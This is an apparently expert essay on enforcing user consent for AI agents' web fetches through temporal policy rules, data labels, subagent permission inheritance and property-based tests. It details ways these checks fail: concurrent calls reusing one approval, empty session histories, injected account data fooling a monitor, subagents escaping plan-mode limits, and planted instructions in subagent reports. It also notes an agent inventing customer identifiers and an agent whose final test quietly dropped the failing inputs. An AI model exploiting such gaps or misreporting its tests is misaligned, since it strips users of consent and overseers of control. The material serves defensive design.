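Consent to a fetch usually involves two events. For example, the user approves docs.example at 10:00, and the agent requests a page from it at 10:05. With Cedar alone, the harness has to match the request to the approval and set `grantCoversRequest`, so the hard parts of enforcing consent, such as expiry and revocation, stay in the harness's code. A temporal policy moves them into the rule, because its decision can depend on earlier events as well as the current request.

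AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for such rules, in August 2026. It adds temporal conditions to Cedar and keeps Cedar's way of combining permit and forbid rules.

### The fetch rule in Dogwood

AgentCore's gateway keeps a history of the tool calls in each session. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, it records three kinds of event: a `request` when it authorises a call, a `response` when the tool returns successfully, and an `error` when a policy denies the call or the tool fails.

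A click on an approval prompt isn't a tool call, so it won't appear in this history unless the developer makes asking for approval a tool. Suppose the gateway offers three tools: `AskUser` shows the user a host and returns their answer, `RevokeConsent` withdraws an approval, and `Fetch` requests a page. A simple consent rule is:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Fetch", resource)
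when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"AskUser"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.host: context.input.host,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

`formerly within 1h` means that at least one matching event happened in the last hour. The `input.host` line requires the approval to be for the host the agent is now requesting. The `output.approved` line is easy to forget, but without it a refusal would count as consent, because `AskUser` returns successfully even when the user says no. `AskUser` also needs its own permit rule, because a denied call leaves an error in the history instead of a response.

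This rule still ignores revocation. For that, Dogwood has `since within`:

```
when temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"RevokeConsent"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.host: context.input.host }
    since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"AskUser"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.host: context.input.host,
        output.approved: true }
};
```

The condition holds if the user approved the host within the last hour and nobody has revoked that approval since. The two versions differ after a revocation:

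| Time | Event | With `formerly` | With `since` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | User approves docs.example | | |
| 10:05 | Fetch from docs.example | Allow | Allow |
| 10:20 | User revokes the approval | | |
| 10:25 | Fetch from docs.example | Allow | Deny |
| 10:30 | User approves again | | |
| 10:35 | Fetch from docs.example | Allow | Allow |
| 11:40 | Fetch from docs.example | Deny | Deny |

`RevokeConsent` also needs a permit rule. If a policy denied it, the history would contain an error instead of a request, and the approval would stay in effect.

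The rule is slightly cruder than the property it implements, because it makes every approval expire after an hour instead of giving each its own expiry time.

### Counts, sums and simultaneous calls

Some promises limit how much an agent does, such as contacting at most ten hosts an hour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that ordinary past-time logic, which has operators like "formerly" and "since", can't add numbers up. Dogwood therefore also has `count` and `sum`. Because `count` counts events rather than people, a rule that requires two approvals would accept two from the same person.

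Totals are easy to get wrong when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports an example from AWS in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap, and all three arrive before any has finished.

| Transfer | Total of completed responses | Decision | Total of requests, including this one | Decision |
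|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| 2 | $0 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| 3 | $0 | Allow | $6,000 | Deny |

The rule that sums responses allows $6,000 in transfers. A test that sends the transfers one at a time could miss this, because if the rule adds the pending amount to the completed total, it correctly refuses the third transfer once the first two have finished. Summing requests fixes the problem, but a transfer that fails later still counts toward the cap.

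AWS's pattern for one-time approvals appears to have the same weakness. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. The rule has to match responses rather than requests, because the current request is already in the history and would otherwise block itself. But if two transfers arrive together, neither will have completed when the other is checked, so one approval can cover both.

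For fetches, a developer could give each approval an identifier, require the fetch to include it, and forbid the second request that uses it:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"Fetch", resource)
when temporal {
    exists (n: Long).
        (count for (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 1h (
                AgentCore::Action::"Fetch"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
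                    input.approvalId: context.input.approvalId }
                && tp(t)))) == n
        && n > 1
};
```

The count includes the current request, so it is 1 on the first use and 2 on the second. Because the model supplies the identifier, the permit rule must also check that it belongs to an approval for this host. A failed fetch uses up its approval, so the user has to answer another prompt.

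A revocation can also arrive between the decision and the fetch. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar gap in a database by forcing changes to occur during it. When the software checked a record and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of all test writes were unsafe, compared with none when a single database statement did both. A gateway can't make a policy check and a web request one indivisible step, but it can keep the gap short by checking just before it forwards the request.

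### When the history is empty

A Dogwood condition considers only events from the current session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller chooses the session's identifier and sends it with each request. If an engine has temporal policies, a request without an identifier fails. A request with a new identifier goes ahead with an empty history.

An empty history is safe for the consent rule, because the gateway finds no approval and denies the fetch. It is unsafe for a rule that forbids fetches after the agent has read a file of passwords. In a new session, the gateway finds no record of the read and allows the fetch, even if the passwords are still in the model's conversation. The same difference appears whenever an event is missing:

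| What happens to the earlier event | "Permit only after approval" | "Forbid after reading secrets" |
|---|---|---|
| It was in another session | Deny | Allow |
| It is older than the rule's time window | Deny | Allow |
| The gateway hasn't recorded it yet | Deny | Allow |
| The agent used a route outside the gateway | Deny | Allow |

AWS gives this warning about rate limits, which it says are not a security control against a determined caller, but the warning applies equally to any forbid rule that depends on history. The harness should choose the session identifier, and model-written code should be unable to change it. For the password file, it is safer to store a lasting mark on the conversation and pass it to Cedar as an ordinary fact. If the mark is missing or unreadable, the rule should treat the conversation as having read secrets.

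The third row of the table concerns timing. AWS records a response shortly after the call completes, so an agent that fetches immediately after reading a secret might do so before AWS has recorded the read's response. Matching the read's `request` event avoids this delay.

AWS's quotas, as listed in August 2026, allow 25 temporal policies per policy engine, three temporal operators per policy and a time window of at most 24 hours. A user's "don't ask again" can't be a temporal approval, because it would lapse within a day, so it has to become an ordinary Cedar rule or a stored grant. In a long session, the password rule also stops applying a day after the read.

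### The price of using history

A rule that depends on earlier actions needs a reliable record of them. According to InfoQ, AWS asks anyone who runs Dogwood to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for fields and actions, durable storage, a log of decisions, a retention policy and strict separation between customers. AWS offers its reference interpreter for experiments and says not to use it for authorisation in production. AWS later announced a Dogwood Local Engine, which may suit coding agents better, since their built-in tools don't go through AgentCore's gateway.

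In AgentCore itself, the agent can't edit the history because it never touches the store that holds it, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article. The history can still be incomplete if requests pass through another company's gateway and that gateway doesn't forward the token that links them to the session. AWS's temporal policies also don't control requests between a gateway and an agent runtime in a different account or region.

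Evaluation can also get slower as the log grows, but for most teams the bigger loss is Cedar's automated analysis, which doesn't support temporal conditions. For example, a team might copy two of AWS's examples for the same tool. The approval example permits the tool only after an approval. The rate-limit example forbids too many calls, and AWS says to pair it with a plain permit so that calls below the limit go through. Since any one permit is enough, the plain permit makes the approval unnecessary. A comparison with a reference policy would catch this mistake in pure Cedar, but in Dogwood someone has to notice it or test for it.

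A team can keep part of the analysis by checking the history separately from the policy decision. Dogwood already turns each temporal condition into a Cedar context field and fills it in from the history before Cedar evaluates the request. The harness can do the same with `grantCoversRequest`, so the comparison with a reference policy still works and the team only needs to test the code that calculates the flag. For a single consent promise, calculating the flag in the harness is probably better. Dogwood becomes more attractive when a product has many rules about sequences, because the harness would need separate code for each one.

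### Other ways to check a trace

AgentSpec, from *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. The response can be to ask the user, which suits consent better than simply blocking the action. In its tests, AgentSpec prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of code-agent cases and added only milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for household-style agents, 95.56% of the cases the rules flagged were risky, but the rules missed 29% of the risky cases, which is a worse error for a safety rule than a false alarm.

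SOTERIA's monitor adds each proposed call to the trace so far, checks whether the longer trace would break any rule, and blocks the call if it would. Before running anything, the system also writes a plan and tries to prove that the plan follows the rules. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent gets the remaining steps of the plan and can look for another way forward. In tests by He and colleagues, SOTERIA completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than the best competing method, depending on the model and benchmark. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe a related framework that uses rules over traces to measure and train agents as well as to enforce procedures.

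Both Dogwood and SOTERIA assume that one component has the whole history. That assumption fails if several agents run on different machines without a shared gateway. Suppose the user revokes an approval at 10:20, and an agent elsewhere fetches at 10:21, before the revocation reaches it. Causal Past Logic, a rule language for distributed agent workflows, bases such decisions on the events an agent could have information about. Each agent can provably compute the correct answer locally. The 10:21 fetch is therefore allowed, which is consistent with the information available to the agent but isn't what the user wanted. For consent, a shared gateway is better if the product can have one.

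### When a rule needs labels on data

An event history records what the agent did, but not where the contents of a request came from. Data labels record that origin by marking a piece of data, for example as "secret" or "from an untrusted page", and software copies the label to everything derived from that data.

| Promise | What the check needs |
|---|---|
| Fetch only from approved hosts | History |
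| Contact at most ten hosts an hour | History |
| Make no fetches after reading a secret file | History |
| Never send text from a secret file, but allow other fetches | Labels |
| Ask before opening an address that came from an untrusted page | Labels |

The third promise is a crude substitute for the fourth. Under the third, a coding agent that reads one password at the start of a session would lose web access for the rest of it.

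In CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, one model turns the user's request into a small program without reading any untrusted content. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from web pages and emails. An interpreter runs the program, labels every value and checks the labels before each tool call. In CaMeL's stricter mode, a value that the program sets inside an "if" also gets the condition's labels. This covers a case that SOTERIA's tracking misses, where an agent reads a medical file and then chooses between two fixed addresses.

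FIDES, from Microsoft, labels data by who may read it and whether it is trustworthy. Once the model reads an untrusted page, its later tool calls inherit the "untrusted" label, because the page could have influenced any of them. To keep the label from spreading to everything, FIDES can store the page in a variable and let the model refer to the variable without reading the page.

Labels suit fixed office tasks better than coding. A coding agent's next step often depends on what it has just read, so it can't plan everything in advance. It also runs shell commands, and if it writes labelled text to a file that a command then processes, the command's output has no label unless the tracking extends to the operating system. Labels don't record whether the user approved anything, so a consent promise that covers data needs both labels and a record of approvals.

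History rules can approximate labels by comparing values. An AWS example permits a transfer only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned. A fetch rule could similarly require the address to appear in an earlier search result. This check shows that the search tool returned the address, but not that the address is safe, since anyone can publish a page that appears in search results.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well such comparisons work by replaying recorded AgentDojo runs through a monitor. A rule that flagged every bank transfer fired on 44.0% of the ordinary banking runs. Limiting the rule to transfers to accounts that hadn't appeared in earlier account data lowered that rate to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

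The more precise rule's "known account" test accepted anything in the trace that was formatted like account data. When the researchers added one such line naming the attacker, 94.0% of the flagged banking runs passed. They repaired the rule so that it accepted an account only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. None of the altered runs then passed, and detection on the original runs did not change. The unrepaired and repaired rules gave identical results on clean data, so ordinary tests would not have distinguished them.

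### How well these rules work in practice

Kekatos and colleagues also tested five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. The rules fired on 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the attack sequences in the STAC benchmark. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

The recordings couldn't have produced a better figure for temporal rules than that last one, because each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, which gives the user no chance to approve an action. The rules therefore fired on every risky type of action, as a simple keyword filter would have done. In a product that can ask for approval, 29.3% is closer to a rough estimate of the share of ordinary tasks that would cause a prompt. That share ranges from 11.1% for travel to 79.2% for banking.

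In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs, but those runs contain no attacks. None of the three attack benchmarks the researchers examined records real times, so they could test time limits only on logs they had written themselves. On those logs, the monitor correctly applied a 24-hour limit, accepting a 12-hour-old consent and rejecting a 48-hour-old one. There is still little evidence on how time limits perform with real agents.

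Blocking bad actions is only useful if the agent can then finish the task properly. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using 2,970 runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two fairly small models. In some runs, a second copy of the model checked each action against the written policy and sent rejected actions back for revision. The checker intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant actions for one model on the retail tasks, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both correct and free of violations. The table compares runs with and without the checker.

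| Model and tasks | Completed, without → with | Completed safely, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe completion was just as rare without the checker, so the study doesn't show that blocking prevented it. The models were already poor at these tasks. The 94.1% is also less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that proposed the same bad action three times added three interceptions to the count. After the third rejection, the system let the last proposal through, though this happened in under 1.5% of the runs with a checker. The clearest drawback was that the versions with planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

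Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in retail involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a checker, a customer declined to give their details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the benchmark counted the task as completed. A rule requiring a customer's details to match something the customer had said would have blocked the lookup, and ordinary code can check such a rule more reliably than another copy of the same model can.

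The wording of a refusal also affects what an agent does next. Zheng and colleagues compared what models did after a guard blocked a change. When the notice reported only that the record's version had changed, the models tried again in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the fault. When it named the failed condition, they tried again in under 3%. Part of the difference arose because the second notice also came with fresher data. For a consent rule, the refusal should state that no current approval covers this host and that the agent can ask for one.

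Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine of the field's main claims and gave seven of them the lowest grade, "very low" certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, and the verifier tax rests only on the study by Sah and colleagues. The survey's systematic search ended in May 2026, before Dogwood's release. A team considering temporal rules will therefore learn more from its own traffic than from published percentages. It can use AgentCore's log-only mode to measure how often a temporal rule would have refused an ordinary fetch.

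## Carrying restrictions across modes and subagents

A consent rule has to hold for every agent in a run, including the subagents that the main agent often starts. If the user puts the main agent in a read-only mode and it starts a subagent with the product's default permissions, the subagent still shouldn't be able to do anything the user has ruled out. The harness can guarantee this by granting a subagent a permission it requests only if its parent already has that permission, and by applying every prohibition on the parent to the subagent too.

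### The rule and an example

Let *R(c)* be the actions that subagent *c* requests, explicitly or by default, and *H(p)* the actions its parent *p* holds authority for. The subagent then holds:

*H(c)* = *R(c)* ∩ *H(p)*

A subagent inherits all of its parent's prohibitions and can add its own. If *D(p)* is the set of actions the parent must not take and *N(c)* is the set that the subagent's own definition prohibits, then the subagent's full set of prohibitions is *D(c)* = *D(p)* ∪ *N(c)*.

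Most products can also answer "ask", so in practice the harness takes the stricter of the two answers. Here the parent is read-only and must ask before fetching, while subagents by default can read, edit and fetch:

| Action | Parent | Subagent's default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit a project file | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Fetch from docs.example | Ask | Allow | Ask |

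A product that used only the defaults would let the subagent edit files and would skip the prompt before the fetch. Testers could easily overlook the missing prompt, because the obvious way to test a read-only mode is to try editing a file.

The same rule applies if the subagent starts another subagent, so *H* can shrink but not grow at each level. A developer who shows that every launch obeys the rule has therefore shown that it holds for agent trees of any depth.

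Coordinators seem to break the rule because some teams deliberately give the main agent no editing tools, so that it plans the work and hands the edits to a specialist. If the harness intersects the specialist's permissions with the coordinator's tools, the specialist can't edit either. The harness can avoid this by tracking an agent's authority for the task separately from the tools it uses itself. The coordinator then has authority to have files edited, even though it has no edit tool. In a read-only mode, no agent has that authority, because the user asked for no edits.

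### How OpenCode's repairs went

The code of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, doesn't make this distinction. Its plan mode stops the main agent from editing files while it plans. From version 1.14.31, OpenCode passed the parent session's denials on to subagents. But plan mode keeps its ban on edits in the plan agent's rules, which weren't part of the session, so a subagent started from plan mode could still edit files.

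OpenCode released a repair in version 1.14.46, in May 2026. According to a proposed patch, *fix(task): subagent explicit edit:allow overrides parent edit:deny* (OrShmuel22, 2026), the repair passed down every denial in the parent agent's rules, so subagents lost tools that the parent had denied only to itself. OpenCode applied the last matching rule, so the inherited denials, which came after the subagent's own rules, overrode them.

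The next fix passed down only bans on editing. Workers could read files and run commands again, but a coordinator that couldn't edit still blocked its editor subagent from editing. OrShmuel22 proposed ignoring the parent's ban whenever the subagent's definition explicitly allows edits. This would have fixed the coordinators but partly reopened the original hole, since a custom subagent with that permission could edit when started from plan mode. The plan-mode tests still passed because none of their subagents has a definition that explicitly allows edits.

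That patch was not in the code on 1 June, when *fix(opencode): inherit MCP tool allow permissions in subagent sessions* (Kurki, 2026) proposed a change to the same function. At that point, the code passed down an agent's own denials only for edits. If a parent agent's rules denied web fetches, its subagents didn't inherit that denial, so the repair for edits didn't help enforce a ban on fetches.

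Kurki wanted to fix a different problem, that subagents could see MCP tools but couldn't run them. The patch copies the parent session's approvals for those tools, along with any rule that allows everything, and places them after the inherited denials. Because the last matching rule wins, a copied "allow everything" rule would override plan mode's ban on edits. None of the patch's three new tests combines such a rule with that ban.

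Later in June, subagents went back to using their own configured permissions, according to the release notes for OpenCode 1.17.2. Under the current documentation for version 2, a custom subagent's permissions need not be a subset of its parent's. The published rules for the plan agent deny most edits but don't stop it from starting subagents, and the default policy allows edits. Read together, these rules would let a custom subagent with default permissions edit files when started from plan mode, which is the original defect. Anyone who relies on plan mode should test this on their own version.

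OpenCode now has a safer way to enforce firm limits. A separate policy runs after all the permission rules and saved approvals and can only turn "allow" or "ask" into "deny", so the order of the permission rules can't override it. But a policy written in a configuration file doesn't turn on automatically when a user enters plan mode.

### What the regression test states

The first repair left behind a useful test, `plan-mode-subagent-bypass.test.ts`, in the `anomalyco/opencode` repository. It calls the function that the product uses to build a subagent's permissions, merges the result with the subagent's own rules, and checks the answer. In simplified form:

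```
inherited = derive(parentSession, planAgent, subagent)
effective = merge(subagent.rules, inherited)
expect evaluate("edit", "/some/file.ts", effective) == "deny"
```

Before this, the test confirms that the plan agent itself can't edit, so that it can't pass merely because someone has changed what plan mode means. The version of the file in a fork of OpenCode also covers the coordinators:

| Parent | Subagent | Expected behaviour |
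|---|---|---|
| Plan agent | Built-in general agent | Cannot edit |
| Plan agent | Custom agent with default permissions | Cannot edit |
| Coordinator that denies itself reading and shell commands | Worker whose rules allow both | Can read and run commands |
| Session that denies shell commands | Worker whose rules allow them | Cannot run commands |

A developer can fail the plan-agent cases by making inheritance too loose, or the coordinator case by making it too strict. Users of the code editor Cursor have complained about both mistakes. *Subagent readonly flag doesn't work* reports a read-only subagent that edited code in a January 2026 version. In *Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks*, read-only subagents couldn't write their findings to a temporary folder, so the parent looked for a file that didn't exist. An explicit exception for that folder would fix this,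 and OpenCode's plan agent has a similar exception for its plan files.

The OpenCode test repeats the product's merging step instead of starting a real subagent, so it would still pass if the product began merging the rules in a different order. It also has no case for fetches. A fetch case should include a parent agent that must ask permission before fetching, because a test that covers only "allow" and "deny" would miss a subagent that fetches without asking.

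### What Claude Code's subagents inherit

A custom subagent in Claude Code is usually a text file with a few settings at the top. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent gets every tool available to subagents if its file lists none, and it inherits the main conversation's mode if its file doesn't name one. Deny rules in Claude Code's settings also apply to subagents. Anthropic states elsewhere that these rules block in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts, so they are the most dependable way to pass a restriction down to subagents.

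Modes only sometimes follow the intersection rule. In the last column below, a decision by the user counts as stricter than one by the auto-mode classifier.

| Main conversation | Mode in the subagent's file | Mode it runs in | Stricter of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Accept edits | Plan | Plan |
| Manual | Bypass permissions | Manual (from version 2.1.267) | Manual |
| Manual | Auto | Auto, if available | Manual |
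| Auto | Manual | Auto | Manual |
| Bypass permissions | Plan | Bypass permissions | Plan |

If the parent is in Manual mode and the subagent is in auto mode, a classifier can decide whether to allow the subagent's fetches, even though the user chose to make those decisions. If the parent bypasses permissions, a subagent whose author chose plan mode runs without plan mode's protection. The subagent's tool list still applies, so authors should use it to restrict the subagent. A subagent whose list includes the shell can still use the shell to reach the web.

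Restrictions can also disappear by accident. Claude Code ignores a misspelt setting without reporting an error, so a typo in `disallowedTools` leaves the subagent with the tools its author meant to remove. From version 2.1.296, Claude Code records such settings in the debug log. If a project's subagent file contains a hook that checks each command, Claude Code skips the hook until the user trusts the folder, but still runs the subagent. For subagents that come from plugins, it always ignores hooks in the subagent's own file. In all of these cases, the subagent runs without the intended restriction, and it would be safer for Claude Code to refuse to start it.

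A subagent's file can also name MCP servers that the main conversation doesn't have, which gives the subagent a way to fetch external content that its parent lacks. An administrator's restrictions on servers still apply. As of version 2.1.238, Claude Code also waits for the user to trust the folder before loading servers defined in a project's subagent files.

Restrictions stated only in conversation are even weaker, because most subagents start without the conversation history. If the user typed "don't contact files.example", such a subagent receives the restriction only if Claude repeats it in the task description. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents also skip the project's instruction files at startup.

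In June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reported that subagents started by workflows in Claude Code 2.1.168 could inherit permissive modes, including one that bypasses all prompts. Anthropic's documentation stated that these subagents always ran in accept-edits mode. The report listed ways to turn workflows off but no fix.

### Codex and other designs

For Codex, the clearest evidence concerns command rules. A source-code change titled *fix(subagents) share execpolicy by default* makes subagents share the parent's rules, except for a special subagent called the guardian. Subagents therefore inherit permissions as well as prohibitions. An "allow" rule in Codex also lets a command run outside the sandbox, so a rule written for the main agent lets its subagents run that command outside the sandbox too. A team that uses Codex should test the other two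 points on its own version by starting a subagent whose definition leaves out the sandbox mode, having it attempt a blocked fetch, and recording which limits apply and where the approval prompt appears.

"Omitted" doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets developers give each subagent its own file rules:

| Product | If the subagent's permissions are left out | If the definition includes them |
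|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (modes) | The main conversation's mode | The main conversation's mode decides whether they count |
| OpenCode version 2 | The default policy and the user's global rules | They come last, so they win |
| LangChain (file rules) | The parent's rules | They replace the parent's rules completely |

In LangChain's design, a developer who specifies one extra ban for a subagent also discards all of the parent's bans for that subagent. Under the intersection rule, a subagent can't have more permissions than its parent, whether or not the developer specifies the subagent's permissions.

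### Which approvals carry over

With several agents and modes, a developer also has to decide which agents an approval covers and whether it survives a change of mode.

Suppose the user approves docs.example for the main agent at 10:00, and a subagent requests a page from it at 10:05. The argument for extending the approval to the subagent is that the main agent could have made the same request, so another prompt protects very little. Claude Code allows 20 subagents at a time by default, and if each one prompted the user, people would soon start approving requests without reading them. The argument against is that the subagent has its own context, which may include a private file the main agent never opened or a web page that is influencing its actions.

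Most of that objection goes away if approvals cover the data as well as the destination, because a request that carries text from a private file then falls outside the approval whichever agent sends it. Subagents can reasonably inherit approvals of that kind. If an approval names only a host, asking the user again for each subagent is easier to defend. In either case, the harness needs one record of approvals for the whole tree of agents. Otherwise two subagents could each use the same one-time approval, or one could keep using an approval the user has revoked.

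Approvals can also pass from a subagent to its parent. Claude Code's subagents run in the background by default, and their permission prompts appear in the main session with the subagent's name. A lasting answer applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. This reduces the number of prompts, but a user who sees the subagent's name may well think they are approving only that subagent. In OpenCode, "Allow always" saves a rule for the entire project, and some tools propose a pattern that matches everything. An approval given to a subagent should probably end when the subagent does, unless the prompt offers and describes a wider scope.

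The main agent may hold approvals for docs.example, a package registry and a company server when it sends a subagent to read release notes. Passing on all three avoids interruptions, since nobody knows in advance where the links will lead. But the subagent has no use for the company server, and an agent that reads web pages is the most likely to encounter planted instructions. A good compromise is to let the parent choose a subset of its approvals when it starts the subagent. The parent is a model and may choose badly, but under the intersection rule it can only narrow what the subagent gets.

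Mode changes are harder to handle. If the user approves docs.example in Manual mode and then switches to a planning mode, keeping the approval makes sense because planning often requires reading documentation. But a user who moves to a stricter mode may want to slow everything down, including fetches they agreed to earlier. A workable default is to keep approvals that a person gave, unless the new mode forbids the action altogether. Approvals from a classifier should lapse when the user switches to Manual, because the user is switching to make those decisions themselves.

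Some developers go further and don't let approvals override the mode at all. In another agent product, *fix(permission): close plan-mode bypass via subagent and bash ask path* makes plan mode refuse any request to use a tool that isn't read-only, without prompting the user. The user has to leave plan mode first, which adds a step but prevents them from undoing the mode with a careless click.

Whatever the developer decides must apply to subagents that are already running. If the harness works out a subagent's permissions once, at 10:05, and the user enters plan mode at 10:10, the subagent can keep editing. OpenClaw's *tool policy*, part of an open-source agent's documentation, describes restrictions on subagents that the software recomputes every turn, including in resumed sessions, and that ordinary allow rules can't override. To check for consent, the harness should look at the current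 mode and approvals at every request. It should also check the history of the whole agent tree, because a subagent with an empty history would pass any rule against fetching after a secret has been read, even if another agent had read one.

### Why a subagent's report stays untrusted

When a subagent reads a web page and reports back, its report contains content from outside the product. If the page contains an instruction, the subagent may repeat it in the summary, perhaps more persuasively than the page did. The main agent may then be more inclined to follow the instruction because it asked for the report. Under the labelling rules described earlier, a summary of an untrusted page is itself untrusted, however many agents have rewritten it.

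The report can't supply consent either. If it contains a claim such as "the user has approved files.example", the harness should check its own record for the approval. Claude Code adds a header to reports that a subagent returns as its result, warning the main agent that any instructions or claims of approval inside come from the subagent and don't carry the user's authority. In auto mode, the classifier also reviews the subagent's work and its report before delivery.

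Claude Code also scans each report for text that imitates its own system messages or mentions permission settings. It neutralizes the imitations and adds a warning line to some reports, but it removes nothing and doesn't check whether the content is malicious. A planted instruction in ordinary prose, such as a suggestion to download a helpful file, may not match these patterns. The consent promise depends on the usual permission checks, which Anthropic says still apply to tool calls prompted by a report.

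Developers can reduce the risk further by limiting what the subagent returns. If the main agent only needs to know which version of a library fixed a bug, the subagent can return a version number in a fixed format, which leaves very little room for an instruction. If the task needs a free-text summary, the harness can keep the "untrusted" label on it and ask the user before opening any address in it.

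## Testing the product with generated cases

OpenCode's regression tests covered the combinations of parent and subagent that someone had already thought of, so a patch could pass them and still reintroduce the original defect in another combination. Approvals, revocations and mode changes can also happen in any order, so there are far too many cases to write by hand. In property-based testing, a developer states what must always be true and a program generates the cases.

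### The parts of a property-based test

The developer writes a generator, which produces inputs, and a check that the property holds for each input and the program's output. A library then runs the test on the generated inputs. The Python library Hypothesis uses 100 inputs by default (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*). If an input fails, Hypothesis shrinks it by looking for a smaller input that still fails.

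The property has to be strong enough to catch a wrong result. If a test checks only that a sorting function returns its list in order, a function that drops elements will pass. For the same reason, the consent test also has to check the companion requirement that approved fetches work.

Naziri and colleagues had a coding agent write property-based tests for ten programs, including compilers and databases, and reported 180 bugs found by the tests. Of these, 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, and the other 156 were wrong results, which a test can't detect without a property to check. An unapproved fetch is usually this second kind of bug, because the product keeps running normally afterwards.

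Coding agents can write useful tests, but a person should check which inputs the generator leaves out. In one session, an agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, OOPSLA 2025) compares property-based tests with ordinary unit tests. Ravi and Coblenz inserted artificial faults, called mutations, into 40 projects and counted how many the tests caught. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many as the average unit test. A property-based test runs many inputs, so this doesn't mean it finds 50 times as many faults in the same computing time. Of the mutations found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. Most were probably easy to trigger, so the study is weaker evidence about defects that need an unusual sequence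 of events.

### Replacing the model with a script

A test driven by a live model checks the harness only against the calls the model happens to make. A good model may never request a page after the user has revoked approval, so the test may not show whether the harness would block such a request.

The developer can instead replace the model with a script that returns the generated tool call in the format the harness expects, so that the harness processes it as if a model had written it. The test then checks which calls the harness permits, including ones that no current model is likely to make. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists two worth including: a call that sets a flag to disable the sandbox, and a call whose description claims that the action is already approved. Neither the flag nor the claim should change the harness's decision.

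A script also makes a run repeatable and avoids model fees. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, a paper from BMW and AWS, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) script the model's behaviour for this reason. They record a trace of each run and check it with automatic assertions. Measuring how often a real model would attempt a bad call requires a live model.

### A stateful test for the fetch promise

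Since consent depends on earlier events, the test has to generate sequences of actions. Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* describes how to do this. The test applies each action to the real program and to a simple model of what the program should do, then compares the results.

The test of the fetch promise runs the real harness with four substitutes: a scripted model, a simulated user, a clock the test controls, and a network that records every connection and returns prepared pages. The simulated user refuses every prompt during a fetch, so the only approvals are those the test has recorded. In this simplified example, "offline" mode forbids all fetches, and subagents share the main agent's approvals and mode.

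```
test consent(settings, steps):          # the generator chooses both
    net     = RecordingNetwork()
    model   = ScriptedModel()
    harness = start_harness(settings, net, model, FakeClock())

    # Reference model
    grants = settings.standing_grants   # host -> expiry time
    mode   = "normal"
    may_fetch(host) = mode == "normal"
                      and host in grants
                      and now() <= grants[host]

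    for step in steps:
        match step:
            approve(host, minutes):
                harness.approve(host, minutes)
                grants[host] = later of (grants[host], now() + minutes)
            revoke(host):
                harness.revoke(host)
                remove host from grants
            set_mode(m):
                harness.set_mode(m)
                mode = m
            start_subagent(parent):
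                harness.start_subagent(parent)
            wait(minutes):
                advance_clock(minutes)
            fetch(agent, route, host):
                model.next_call = tool_call(route, host)
                harness.run_turn(agent)

        contacted = net.hosts_contacted_during(step)
        for host in contacted:
            assert may_fetch(host)
        if step is fetch(agent, route, host)
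           and may_fetch(host) and settings.enables(route, host):
            assert host in contacted
```

The first assertion checks consent after every step, including steps that shouldn't cause any fetch, such as starting a subagent. The second checks that approved fetches work unless the settings disable that route or host.

The reference model is tiny because the promise doesn't depend on which agent makes the request or which route the request takes. The harness may have separate code for its web tool, shell proxy and subagents, but one rule gives the expected answer for all of them. To test approvals that cover whole requests, a developer would replace each host with a combination of destination, operation, account and data.

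The prepared pages can include redirects. If docs.example redirects to files.example and the harness follows the redirect without approval, the recorder logs a second host and the first assertion fails.

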